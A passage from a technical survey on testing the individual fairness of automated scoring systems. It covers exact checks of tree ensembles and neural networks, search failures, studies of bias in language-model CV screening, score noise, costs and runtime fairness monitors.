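A bank may be able to find discriminatory pairs among its real applicants without random testing or guided search. If it has 50,000 applicants and its files record two sexes, it can switch the sex in every file and query the model 50,000 more times. This identifies every applicant whose outcome depends on their recorded sex and gives the exact share of applicants affected. Sampling and search become useful when the model is new and has no applicants yet, or when there are too many combinations of protected attributes to try.

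A fairness contract is different because a counterpart may differ from the applicant in every attribute. For one applicant, guided search is the better choice if violations are rare and the scores can guide the search toward them. Random draws near her would do almost as well if many of her possible counterparts produced violations.

To estimate a rate across a population, the tester should draw people from it at random. She may also want a different kind of test. Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, work with models that return a number, such as a predicted grade. They calculate how much the data would have to change for the model to treat two groups equally, and whether a change that large could be due to chance. On student records, they found significant differences between the sexes with several models. Such a test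 supports a conclusion about the groups, but it doesn't identify a student whose grade someone should review.

The two methods also work together. Suppose a university draws 300 applicants at random, runs a guided search around each, and finds a violation for 15 of them. Because the draw was random, the university can estimate that the search would find violations for about 5 percent of all its applicants, give or take 2.5 points. The true share of applicants with a violation may be higher, since the search can miss some, but apart from sampling error it can't be lower.

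## Tree ensembles and neural networks: violations the search does not find

To measure how often a search misses violations, a tester has to know where the violations are. Nobody knows this for a large commercial scoring system, but some models are small enough for a program to check every group of applicants that the model treats alike. Testers can then compare what the search tools find with the results of this full check.

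Tree ensembles suit this purpose well. A tree ensemble is a set of decision trees that each return a number, and the model adds or averages them to get its prediction. Lenders and other financial firms use these models widely.

### Dividing applicants into boxes

Zhao and colleagues presented the program BoxQTE in December 2025. It relies on decision trees using only simple tests, such as whether an applicant's income is below 300. In their example, a model with three trees decides on a loan from the applicant's income, age and a code for race. An applicant with an income of 500, race code 1 and an age of 40 gets 0.85 from the first tree, 0.70 from the second and 0.72 from the third. The total of 2.27 converts to a probability of about 0.91, so the model approves the loan.

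Anyone else with an income from 300 up to 600, a race code below 2 and an age below 50 takes the same path through every tree and gets the same result. These applicants form a box. The three trees have three, four and two paths, so there are at most 24 boxes, and together they cover all possible applicants.

BoxQTE then looks for pairs of boxes with different outcomes. Suppose the model refuses everyone in a second box, which covers the same incomes as the first, race codes of 2 and above, and ages 30 to 80. A 40-year-old in the first box would fall in the second if only the race code changed, so that file is discriminatory, but a 20-year-old would not. The violating part of the first box is its overlap with the second in the unprotected attributes, which here means ages 30 to 50. If the tester also allows the two people to differ by up to five years in age, the violating part grows to ages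 25 to 50. BoxQTE calculates this region for each such pair of boxes and adds up the sizes, without counting any file twice.

The ensembles in the experiments had 50 trees with up to eight paths each, which makes as many as 10<sup>45</sup> combinations of paths. A constraint solver keeps this manageable by listing only the combinations that some applicant could follow. If time runs out, BoxQTE still returns a lower and an upper limit for the share of fair files, because it tracks how much of the input space is still unsettled. It finished all 25 of the main tests, in 131 seconds on average. But the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble, and BoxQTE may therefore be unable to handle much larger models.

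### Checking the search tools against the answers

Zhao and colleagues gave four search tools an hour on each of ten combinations of model and protected attribute. Other researchers had already tested three of the tools, Themis, symbolic generation and ExpGA, on credit and income models. The fourth, AFT, queries the model, fits a single decision tree to the outputs and uses it to pick files likely to be discriminatory.

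The table gives the number of discriminatory files that each tool found in four of the tests. The second column shows what share of all possible files is discriminatory, according to BoxQTE.

| Data and protected attribute | True share | Themis | Symbolic generation | ExpGA | AFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, age | 0.36% | 91 | 309 | 6,801 | 94,328 |
| German credit, age | 0.04% | 12 | 29 | 1,930 | 66 |
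| Law students, race or age | 0.09% | 75 | 0 | 18,481 | 0 |
| Law students, sex | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Zhao and colleagues label the protected attribute in the third row as race in one place and age in another.)

Symbolic generation and AFT found no discriminatory files in either of the law student tests. None existed in the test for sex discrimination, but in the other test 9 in every 10,000 possible files were discriminatory, and neither tool found one in an hour. A tester who saw only the tools' results could not tell the two cases apart.

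Themis found 75 discriminatory files in the same model by drawing files at random. When 0.09 percent of files are discriminatory, about 3,300 random draws give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, so the two guided tools missed violations that simple sampling finds easily. AFT still found the most violations of the four tools in five of the seven tests where violations existed. Its weakness is probably that it relies on a single tree, which may fail to reproduce a small irregularity in an ensemble of 50.

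For 99.96 percent of possible files, changing the applicant's age makes no difference to the credit model's result. ExpGA, the best search tool on this model, found 1,930 discriminatory files in an hour, while BoxQTE produced 999,987 in 31.7 seconds. BoxQTE needs access to the trees themselves, whereas the four search tools need only the model's outputs, so it isn't necessarily the better tool for an outside auditor. Its count also reflects the researchers' target of a million files. After spending 27 seconds measuring the violating region, BoxQTE could draw as many files from it as they wanted.

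A million discriminatory files may also come from a single fault. If a model wrongly penalises older applicants who ask for small loans, each combination of their other attributes counts as another discriminatory file. Finding more examples of a known fault usually takes little extra time. In simulations of machines, *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) found that collecting many violations mostly took little more time than finding the first.

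Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, therefore count regions instead of files. Their program, XCount, divides the range of each attribute at every threshold that appears in the trees. Two attributes with two thresholds each make nine regions. XCount estimates how many regions have a partner that differs only in the protected attributes and has a score higher or lower by more than a set amount. The researchers ran it on 3,194 test problems with 10 to 100 trees. Because counting is harder than finding a single pair, the count is approximate, with a guaranteed margin of error. One fault can still be counted as many regions, because thresholds unrelated to the fault can divide it. But a count of regions is less misleading than a count of files, which depends on how finely someone records income or age.

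### Solvers on neural networks

Many neural networks have a structure that a solver can use, although it doesn't consist of boxes. A typical unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't, so each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network's output, before any final conversion to a probability, is a weighted sum of the applicant's attributes plus a constant. The search is difficult because 100 units can have up to about 10<sup>30</sup> on-off patterns.

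Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, explore these patterns one by one. Their program, PyFair, places two copies of the network side by side. Both copies read the same unprotected attributes, but each has its own values for the protected ones. PyFair then works like this:

1. Run both copies on a starting file and record which units are on.
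2. Choose a unit and ask the solver for a file that switches it while leaving the earlier units as they were.
3. If the solver proves that no such file exists, cross off that branch. Otherwise run the new file.
4. If the two copies reach different decisions, report a violation. If they agree, add the newly discovered branches to the list and go back to step 2.

If the list runs out and the solver's description of the network is exact, the network has no discriminatory pairs. In a toy network with two attributes, PyFair found a violation in the seventh round. The researchers then cut the connections from the protected attribute, and PyFair proved in twelve rounds that no violation was left.

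*Fairify* (2022) describes an earlier program of that name, which divides the range of each attribute into pieces and gives the solver one region at a time. Four attributes with ten pieces each make 10,000 regions. One violation proves the network unfair, but proving it fair requires a separate proof for every region. A run that stops early may still have proved that no discriminatory pair exists for applicants in some regions, which would be useful to a reviewer whose applicant is in one of them.

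Huang and colleagues compared Fairify with PyCT, the testing program on which they built PyFair. PyCT takes one file at a time and changes only its protected attributes. On 25 networks trained on census, bank marketing and credit data, PyCT found violations in 23 and Fairify in 19. Only PyCT found violations in five of the networks, and only Fairify did in one. PyCT may have found violations in more networks partly because it had more time. Fairify was limited to 30 minutes per network, while PyCT took longer than that on two of the five networks where only it found violations, even with 30 processes running at once.

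Random sampling would have missed many of these violations. The researchers repeatedly drew 100 files from the data, changed the protected attribute at random and recorded how often the decision changed. After 100 rounds, no decision had changed in six of the 25 networks, but PyCT or Fairify found a violation in five of those six.

Huang and colleagues then ran PyFair on three sets of networks:

| Networks | Violation found | Proved fair | Unknown |
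|---|---|---|---|
| 17 from the census and credit data | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| A biased network and three retrained versions | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 that the researchers had made fair | 0 | 2 | 3 |

One of the two unknown results in the first row is for a network for credit decisions. PyFair reported no violation after about half an hour and more than 2,000 answers from the solver. But Fairify, and only Fairify, had found a violation in this network, between two people of different sexes. PyFair was looking for pairs that differed in age, sex or both, so it should have been able to find that violation. PyCT had also missed it, after testing 1,500 files over more than 14 hours. Huang and colleagues rightly treat their PyFair result as inconclusive.

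In the second row, the retraining reduced the sampled rate of discrimination from 9.3 percent to between 1.0 and 2.6 percent, but PyFair still found a violation in every version.

The last row shows that even an obvious case can be hard to prove. The researchers made these five networks fair by setting to zero every weight that connected the protected attribute, age, to the rest of the network. Anyone who can read the weights can see that age has no effect on the decision. PyFair proved this for one network in 40 seconds and for another in 1,798 seconds, just within the 1,800-second limit. It reached no answer for the other three.

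### The climb between John and Synclair

These results show that searches miss violations, and the hiring example explains how. In that example, a search can fail to reach a violation that is close to its starting point.

Suppose again that the skill subscore in the altered system is flat on both sides of the jump. As the search lowers the skill mark of John's copy from 0.20 towards Synclair's 0.13, the fairness score rises from 0.001 to about 0.126 and drops to −0.054 only at the jump. The search is designed to lower the fairness score, but almost every small step towards Synclair raises it.

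With $\beta$ at 100, the search will hardly ever complete this climb. The theorem of Abbas and colleagues gives the frequency with which a long walk visits the point just before the jump, relative to the exact copy:

$$\exp(-100 \times (0.126 - 0.001)) \approx 0.000004$$

That is about 4 visits for every million visits to the exact copy. If the search changes a mark by at most 0.01 at a time, it will probably miss the violation in 3,000 rounds. With $\beta$ at 10, the ratio is 0.29 and the climb is not a major obstacle, but the search spends more of its time moving off in other directions.

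The search can avoid the climb by lowering the skill mark from 0.20 to 0.13 in a single step, which it always accepts because the fairness score falls. Any skill mark from about 0.10 to 0.13 produces a violation if John's other marks are unchanged, so Synclair is not the only possible target. (Below 0.10, the applicants are far enough apart for the contract to allow the gap.) If the proposal scheme picks one of the five marks at random and redraws it uniformly between 0 and 1, each try has a 0.6 percent chance of hitting this range, and about 500 tries from an exact copy of John give a 95 percent chance of finding the violation. The same search can therefore be almost hopeless or fairly reliable depending on its proposal scheme, which the reviewer never sees.

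### Flat scores

A search for the lowest normalised score would not face this climb, because John and any counterpart with the same total have a normalised score of 1, however far apart they are. But it would face a plateau instead, where no small change indicates which direction to search.

Plateaus are common. Every box of a tree ensemble is a plateau, because all the files in it get the same score. A system that returns only grades from A to D, or only yes and no, has very large plateaus. Ernst and Fejlek (2024) describe the same difficulty with a simulated car in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*. One of their requirements concerns the gear, which can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the margin is constant over large regions of inputs. They tried CMA-ES, a popular optimisation method that tests a group of nearby inputs and moves towards the better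 ones. On this requirement it almost always stopped immediately, because all the inputs in the group had the same margin.

The acceptance rule from the car tests accepts every move that leaves the margin unchanged, so on a plateau the search drifts at random. It may eventually reach the edge, but the other marks can drift as well. If all five of the counterpart's marks have moved by 0.07 when the skill mark reaches 0.13, the counterpart is 0.07 away from John instead of 0.0313. The contract then allows a gap of 0.281, so the jump of 0.18 is no longer enough for a violation.

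### Long files and missing moves

John's file has only five marks. In a file with 50 entries, a search that changes one entry at a time tries each entry about 60 times in 3,000 rounds. That may be enough if a single change reveals the violation. If two particular entries have to change together, there are 1,225 possible pairs, and 3,000 rounds allow fewer than three tries for each.

PyFair took more than 11 hours to find a violation in one of the credit networks. With Fairify's half-hour limit, the result would have been "unknown". A reviewer who must decide about an applicant the same afternoon can't wait 11 hours, but a regulator testing the system before anyone uses it could.

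Searching for longer does not help if the proposal scheme never makes the necessary change. Alexa's counterpart, Syntbad, differs from her only in his university, so a scheme that varied grades and test results but not the university would never find him. It is easy to leave out entries such as a university or an occupation, because they have no natural "slightly more" or "slightly less".

A search can also miss a violation because its steps are too large. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, give the example of a university admissions model that rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They call it a glitch when the output jumps one way and back again as one attribute rises slightly. A search that changes grades in steps of 0.1 goes from 8.6 to 8.7 and never tries 8.65. Chandra and colleagues found glitches in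 almost every published tree ensemble they examined. In a model they had trained to detect breast cancer, the predicted risk fell sharply and rose again within a tiny range of one measurement, and three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

### Ways to miss fewer violations

The simplest remedy is to run the search again from a different starting point. For one requirement on the simulated car, Ernst and Fejlek started CMA-ES from 50 random inputs, and 12 of the runs found a violation. At that success rate, eleven independent runs have a 95 percent chance of finding one. When they added a second condition to the requirement, the same input still violated it, but none of the 50 runs found a violation. The combined margin is the smaller of the two conditions' margins, so the new condition could hide progress on the old one. After 50 failures, the success rate is probably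 below 6 percent per run, and it may be so low that no practical number of restarts would help.

Restarting a fairness monitor's search helps little if every run begins with an exact copy of the applicant, because each run then makes the same climb. Some runs should begin with a random nearby counterpart, since a few of these would start on Synclair's side of the jump.

The tester can also mix step sizes. Large steps get the search across hills like John's, and small steps are needed to find narrow glitches. Since nobody knows in advance what the violation looks like, it makes sense to use both.

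Another option is to replace the search method. Biewer and colleagues designed theirs to allow other optimisation techniques and planned to try some. The choice can matter a lot. For one standard benchmark requirement, *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* lists a tool that found a violation in all ten of its runs, while four others succeeded in seven, four, two and one. Ernst and Fejlek's own method doesn't use the margin. It picks a random target among the possible outputs, takes the earlier input whose output came closest to that target, and changes it at random. This spreads the tests over different kinds of output, so the method can make progress where the margin is flat. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives a language model numerical and verbal feedback on earlier tries and lets it choose the next input. Its experiments were on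 machines, but for applicants with long files, a search that uses the meaning of the entries might be better at guessing which ones to change.

Whatever the method, it's worth spending part of the search time on random draws. Themis found violations in the law student model where two guided tools found none. In *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024), guided generators usually found violations at least as often as random ones, but they did significantly worse on one benchmark. Random draws don't depend on a margin that may be misleading, though they still miss very rare violations.

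None of these remedies helps if a system treats implausible test inputs differently from real ones, because it can then escape detection, much like the diesel cars that recognised the official test.

A proof may be feasible for someone who has access to the model. Chandra and colleagues wrote a program that uses a solver to look for glitches, and in most cases it could handle ensembles of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half. They also proved that detecting glitches is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every ensemble. A reviewer's question should be easier, because one of the two applicants is already known. Naik and colleagues point out that checking a model around a given input requires searching only its neighbourhood, while checking for sensitive pairs requires searching the entire input space. The scoring system's owner could therefore try to prove that no counterpart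 of Alexa's breaks the contract, even if a proof for all possible applicants is infeasible. The contract may need some changes first, because the straight-line distance in the hiring example is harder for a solver to handle than BoxQTE's separate limit for each attribute.

A tester without access to the model's internals could train a tree ensemble to imitate the system and run BoxQTE on the imitation, which Zhao and colleagues suggest as a way to improve tools like AFT. The tester would then submit the suspicious files to the real system, as Biewer and colleagues proposed driving suspicious test cycles on a real car. Any violation confirmed this way is real, but a fair imitation does not prove that the original is fair.

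A developer who is still building a neural network can also make it fair from the start. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) begins with a network that a solver has proved fair for all inputs and trains it with an algorithm that preserves this property. Nobody then has to search the finished network for violations of the standard it was built to meet. A university that has already bought its scoring system can't do this unless the supplier agrees to train a new one.

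## Language models that score written applications

An employer can also use a large language model as a scoring system by giving it a job description and a CV and asking for a score or a yes or no. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many companies and public agencies already use general-purpose models this way, without adapting them to the task. These models are far too large for an exact check like BoxQTE's, so a tester has to rely on sampling and search. But a CV is text, so a search can't adjust it in steps of 0.01 as it can with marks, and changing a single word can change the applicant's qualifications.

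### Three edits to one CV

Suppose a company is hiring a bookkeeper, and a language model gives this 25-word CV a score of 0.62 out of 1:

> Anna Novak. Bookkeeper at a furniture company since 2019. Handles monthly invoices for two shops. Helped train one new colleague. College diploma in accounting, 2018.

A tester makes three counterparts of an application, each with one edit. The fairness contract allows the scores of equally qualified applicants to differ by at most 0.05. The scores here are invented.

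| Edit | Words replaced | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna" becomes "Adam" | 1 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| "Handles monthly invoices for two shops" becomes "Deals with two shops' invoices every month" | 3 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| "Bookkeeper" becomes "Accountant" | 1 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

The first two edits do not change Anna's qualifications. In the third, the tester meant "accountant" as a more polished synonym for "bookkeeper", but accountants usually have more training and do more senior work. The third counterpart is therefore better qualified than Anna, so the gap of 0.09 may be reasonable.

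A search for the pair with the largest score gap is likely to turn up faulty edits, because a good model rewards better qualifications and edits that add some by accident tend to produce large gaps. Even a low rate of faulty edits is therefore a problem. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote the CVs of 102 fictional candidates in five styles each. A program then rejected 5 of the 510 versions because they had lost a required fact or gained a relevant skill. Castleman and colleagues checked 80 of their own pairs by hand and found minor errors in four. At rates of 1 to 5 percent, a search that tries 1,000 edits would include 10 to 50 faulty ones.

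Names and pronouns are the safest details in an application to change. Changing the school is harder because an employer may have a good reason to prefer one school to another, so the tester would need two of the same standing.

The contract also needs a measure of distance between texts. One simple measure is the share of words that differ. Another compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model calculates from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how similar in meaning a model's answers are to two prompts that mention different social groups, with a main similarity threshold of 0.9. Comparing answers this way is useful when the system returns a written assessment instead of a score.

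Neither measure is enough for comparing applicants. Adam's CV and the accountant's each differ from Anna's by one word, and an embedding would probably place "bookkeeper" close to "accountant" too. A better distance function would extract facts such as job titles, years of experience and diplomas from both CVs and compare those. The distance between Anna's CV and Adam's would then be 0, as would the distance between Anna's CV and the reworded version. The extraction can make mistakes, so the reviewer should see both full texts with the changes marked.

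### What happens when the name changes

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of fictional applicants for real American jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, one typically Black and one typically white, and the models answered yes or no to inviting each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while ten of the twelve newer models with results for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

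These averages conceal many differences within pairs. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3 points overall, but its answers differed within 3,643 pairs (15 percent). It therefore favoured the Black name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the white name in about 1,460. A group audit would count only the surplus favouring Black names, although each of the 3,643 pairs is a violation for someone.

Castleman and colleagues found a similar direction in larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4. When a model had to choose between two equally qualified applicants, it usually chose white men least often. GPT-5 showed hardly any difference. When the models could also choose neither applicant, which was the right answer, GPT-5 did so in 98 percent of pairs for a software job and 84 percent for a nursing job.

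*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict both studies. The researchers prepared 2,484 CVs in twelve versions each, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. They asked five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) to estimate a salary, with each model acting both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions.

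But the male and female versions differed in more than names and pronouns. A CV might describe a man as "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman as "empathetic" and a "people manager". Keita and colleagues chose these words because people often describe men and women this way. To test the effect of the wording alone, they gave women the male wording and men the female wording on 300 CVs. The male wording raised the salary in all eight combinations they tried, by 1.0 to 2.9 percent. With the wording held fixed, a male name and pronouns raised the salary significantly in only four of the eight, and never for GPT-4o-mini.

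So some of the apparent preference for men may be a preference for technical leads, which is the same problem as with Anna and the accountant. That can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek, in the role of ordinary recruiter, estimated 1.5 percent higher pay when only the name was male. In the study by Gao and colleagues, a DeepSeek model favoured women for interviews by 2.1 points. The two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek, but a single model could also invite more women to interviews and still suggest lower pay for them. A tester should therefore run the search on the output that the employer uses.

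Including a CV with no name can also help. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score with either a male or a female name than with no name. Comparing only male and female names could have missed this.

### Wording, and edits that should not matter

Changes of wording can have much larger effects than changes of name. Chen and Xiao had six small open models score their candidates one at a time, then compared the order of each pair before and after a change of style. Between 28.5 and 45.6 percent of the comparisons changed. These figures include changes from a tie to a narrow lead, so candidates swapped places less often than that, but the instability is still considerable. The most accurate model ranked the better candidate first in 78 percent of cases, and 30 percent of its comparisons changed.

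In essay marking, *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a Llama model deducted 1.9 points out of 10 for informal language and 0.6 for grammar mistakes, while a Qwen model deducted 1.2 and 0.3. Whether the larger deductions are unfair depends on the task, since formal style may be one of the skills being assessed. By contrast, *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which swapping names in essays had no apparent effect.

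Without controlled edits, it's harder to tell what a model is reacting to. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) examined 12,100 English essays by writers with eleven first languages. Among writers at the same level of proficiency, the model scored speakers of European languages higher than speakers of East Asian ones. The researchers suggest examining the misjudged essays to find which features of the writing are responsible. Controlled edits could then test each feature.

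A model's sensitivity to wording also makes it harder to show that a name changed a score. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's sex in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9 percent of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed the answer in 14.1 percent, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of bias. They recommend comparing every edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes the same share of the text, because larger edits tend to have larger effects. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests were still significant, and none of those concerned sex.

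This may help to explain why switching between masculine and feminine forms affects rankings more in some languages than in others. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) reports that the switch barely affected rankings of candidates in English and Dutch. In French and German, one model's top ten had no candidates in common before and after the switch. These two languages mark gender in many more words, so the switch changes more of the text. Another model moved candidates by 162 places in French but gave almost no overall advantage to either sex.

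A score gap between two names can be unfair to an applicant even if a paraphrase would have caused one just as large. If changing "Anna" to "Adam" raises an application's score by 0.10, and a harmless rewording raises it by the same amount, the reviewer has no good evidence of sex discrimination, but she has good evidence that Anna's score is arbitrary. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) calls this symmetric instability. In that study, one language model summarised CVs under eight different names, and a second model rated the applicant from the summary's one evaluative sentence. With GPT-4o-mini as the second model, no group of names did better overall, but in 14 percent of cases the ratings of the same CV under different names were at least two points apart on a ten-point scale. When GPT-4o-mini read the CV itself, this happened in 5.4 percent of cases.

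### How testers choose the next edit

Most fairness testers for language models use metamorphic testing, which checks how an output should respond to a known change in the input. *GenFair* (2025) gives the example of a sorting program, which should return the same list if someone reverses the input. For a CV, the rule might be that changing the name should not change the score. GenFair generates its test texts automatically and detects more faults than fixed templates or grammar rules.

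*HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) edits real texts instead. It replaces words about race, sex or bodies with words from a dictionary, changing two attributes at once. It keeps the new text only if its grammatical structure is similar to the original's, which reduced the number of invalid tests by a factor of about ten. Across 18 models, 14.61 percent of the edited texts changed the output. A tester who changed only one attribute at a time would have missed about a sixth of these cases.

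The grammar check would not have stopped the tester from changing Anna's job to accountant, though, because both job titles are nouns. One example from Souani and colleagues has a similar weakness. The program changes a film review from "so funny and cute" to "so funny and manly" and treats this as an edit about bodies. A reader might well think the new review expresses a different opinion of the film.

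HINTER works through its dictionary without using earlier results. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to find faults sooner by starting with the kinds of edits that produce the most varied sentences. This order did about as well as, or slightly worse than, one based on which edits had revealed faults before, but it doesn't need records of earlier faults.

A tester in *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026) comes closer to a guided search. A language model reads the previous prompt and answer, then rewrites the prompt in one of four ways, such as making it more specific or asking about differences between groups. The tester stops at the first biased or otherwise unsafe answer, or after five tries. It found 262 prompts that led to such answers, although rewriting without seeing the previous answer might have found some of them too. The feedback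 is also less informative than a fairness score because it doesn't measure how close an answer came to being unsafe.

The largest measured reduction in queries comes from a method that estimates the gap between two groups' scores. *Audit Me If You Can* trains two small models to imitate the system. Both must match all the scores collected so far, but one makes the gap as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The method then queries the system on the texts where the two models disagree most. For a model that detects hate speech, it measured the gap to within 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 when sampling evenly from the groups. For GPT-4.1-mini guessing people's occupations from their biographies, it took 340 queries instead of 1,748. With a looser tolerance of 0.05, the reduction for GPT-4.1-mini was much smaller, from 212 queries to 148.

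None of these testers searches for the worst counterpart of one applicant. A developer could build such a search by having a language model propose edits to Anna's CV based on the earlier scores. The search would reject edits that change her qualifications and use the fairness score to choose which version to edit next.

### When the same CV gets different scores

FairnessMonitor assumes that the same file always gets the same score. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so Anna's CV might score 0.62 in the morning and 0.60 in the afternoon. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but Keita and colleagues point out that even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

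Suppose that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that the model is otherwise perfectly fair, so all of Anna's counterparts have the same true score as she does. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028. Most of these differences stay within the limit of 0.05. But the search keeps the largest, and the largest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The search would therefore report a gap of about 0.09, nearly twice the limit, for a model that treats everyone alike. (If it scores Anna only once and compares every counterpart with that score, the figure is about 0.08.)

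Submitting Anna's CV a second time would produce a violation 97 percent of the time under the three-piece *f* from the hiring example, which sets a limit of 0.001 for an exact copy.

The remedy is to score the reported pair again many times and use only the new scores, because the search selected the original ones for being far apart. With 25 new scores for each CV, the standard error of the average gap is 0.028/5, or about 0.006. A gap that was pure chance will almost certainly shrink to below 0.02, while a true gap of 0.09 will stay close to 0.09. The monitor could then warn the reviewer only if the new average gap exceeds the limit by at least two standard errors, which here means about 0.061 or more. It should also rescore several of the pairs with the largest gaps, because random error may have pushed a real violation out of first place.

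A tester can make a similar mistake when comparing groups. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, consider a tester who compares the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same test. Even if the model treats all six groups alike, the spread will be about 2.25 times as large as the difference, because six random numbers usually spread further than two. The tester should compare the groups' spread with the spread of six runs.

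The full definition of robust cleanness, which Biewer and colleagues needed for cars, allows for varying outputs, but it is a rather weak test for language models. If Anna and Adam could both get any score from 0.5 to 0.7, the model would pass even if she averaged 0.55 and he averaged 0.65. The inequality of Dwork and colleagues compares the probabilities of the scores, so it captures this difference.

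Scoring the same texts again removes only the random error. It doesn't show whether the name itself changed the score or any edit would have had the same effect. In the medical study, 14 of 24 comparisons showed a larger effect than repeated runs of the same prompt, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant when Yang and colleagues compared them with paraphrases. A reviewer who suspects discrimination needs to both rescore the same texts and compare the name's effect with that of paraphrases.

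### What a search costs

Suppose scoring a CV costs a fifth of a cent and takes two seconds. A search with 1,000 counterparts then costs $2 per applicant and takes 33 minutes. The tries for one applicant have to run one after another, because each edit depends on the previous scores, but the monitor can run searches for many applicants at once. Searching for all 4,096 applicants at the imaginary university would cost roughly $8,200 and take about 4.1 million requests, nearly three times the 1,490,400 that Keita and colleagues planned for their whole study. Confirming one pair per applicant with 50 new scores would add 5 percent to the cost, and using a language model to write the edits might double the total.

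A fixed list of edits is much cheaper. Thirty edits with five scores each take 150 requests, which cost 30 cents per applicant. Applicants are also easier to compare, since every application gets the same edits, but a fixed list doesn't allow further edits to follow up a promising result.

Another way to save money is to score every CV twice and search only around those whose two scores differ a lot. Nghiem and colleagues suggest a similar check for summaries. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where changing the name had a large effect on the tone of a summary's evaluative sentence, rerunning the same request did too. Scoring every CV twice would cost the university about $16. But this check would miss a model that consistently gives Anna a lower score than Adam, because both scores would be stable.

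## Monitors of real decisions: what a search around one applicant leaves out

A falsification search has to send made-up applicants to the scoring system. Two recent monitors, Clemont and FairMon, use only the decisions that the system makes about real people, so they work even if the tester isn't allowed to submit test files. Clemont compares each new applicant with earlier ones, and FairMon tracks how whole groups fare over time.

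### Waiting for the second applicant

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, describe Clemont, a program that stores every decision it sees. When a new applicant $x$ gets an outcome $z$, Clemont looks for all earlier applicants $x_i$, with outcomes $z_i$, for whom

$$d_{In}(x, x_i) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad d_{Out}(z, z_i) > \delta.$$

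If people similar to the new applicant got a different outcome, Clemont raises an alarm and lists them for a human expert. This is a fairness contract with a single limit, like the one for diesel cars.

For data about people, Gupta and colleagues measure distance by the attribute in which two applicants differ most. John and Synclair from the hiring example are 0.07 apart by this measure, because their skill marks are 0.20 and 0.13 and their other marks are identical. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, the applicants' score gap of 0.18 raises an alarm once both have applied. Unlike the straight-line distance, this measure doesn't shrink if someone adds columns where both applicants have the same entries.

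The simplest way to find similar applicants is to compare the new one with everyone in storage, but this takes longer as the storage fills up. Clemont can use a k-d tree instead. The tree splits the stored applicants in two by one attribute, such as a grade average above or below 3.0, then splits each half by another attribute, and so on. If the new applicant has a 3.8 and similar people must be within 0.1, the search can skip everyone below 3.0 without looking at them. Adding people to a finished tree is awkward, so Clemont keeps the most recent applicants in a separate list:

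1. Search the tree for similar earlier applicants with a different outcome.
2. Compare the new applicant with each person on the list of recent ones.
3. Report all matches from both steps.
4. Add the new applicant to the list. When the list reaches a set length, build a new tree that includes everyone on it, and empty the list.

The best length for the list depends on how long it takes to build a tree. Suppose building one takes as long as 500,000 comparisons. If Clemont builds a tree after every $\tau$ applicants, the average work per applicant is $500{,}000/\tau$ comparisons for building and about $\tau/2$ for going through the list. The total is lowest when $\tau$ is 1,000, at about 1,000 comparisons plus a quick search of the tree. With 50,000 people stored, comparing the applicant with everyone would take about 50 times as long.

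Gupta and colleagues took models from two earlier studies, none trained to be fair, and ran Clemont on their decisions. The table shows the share of decisions that raised an alarm and the average time Clemont took per decision using a k-d tree.

| Data | Decisions | Alarms, first study's models | Alarms, second study's models | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.30 ms |
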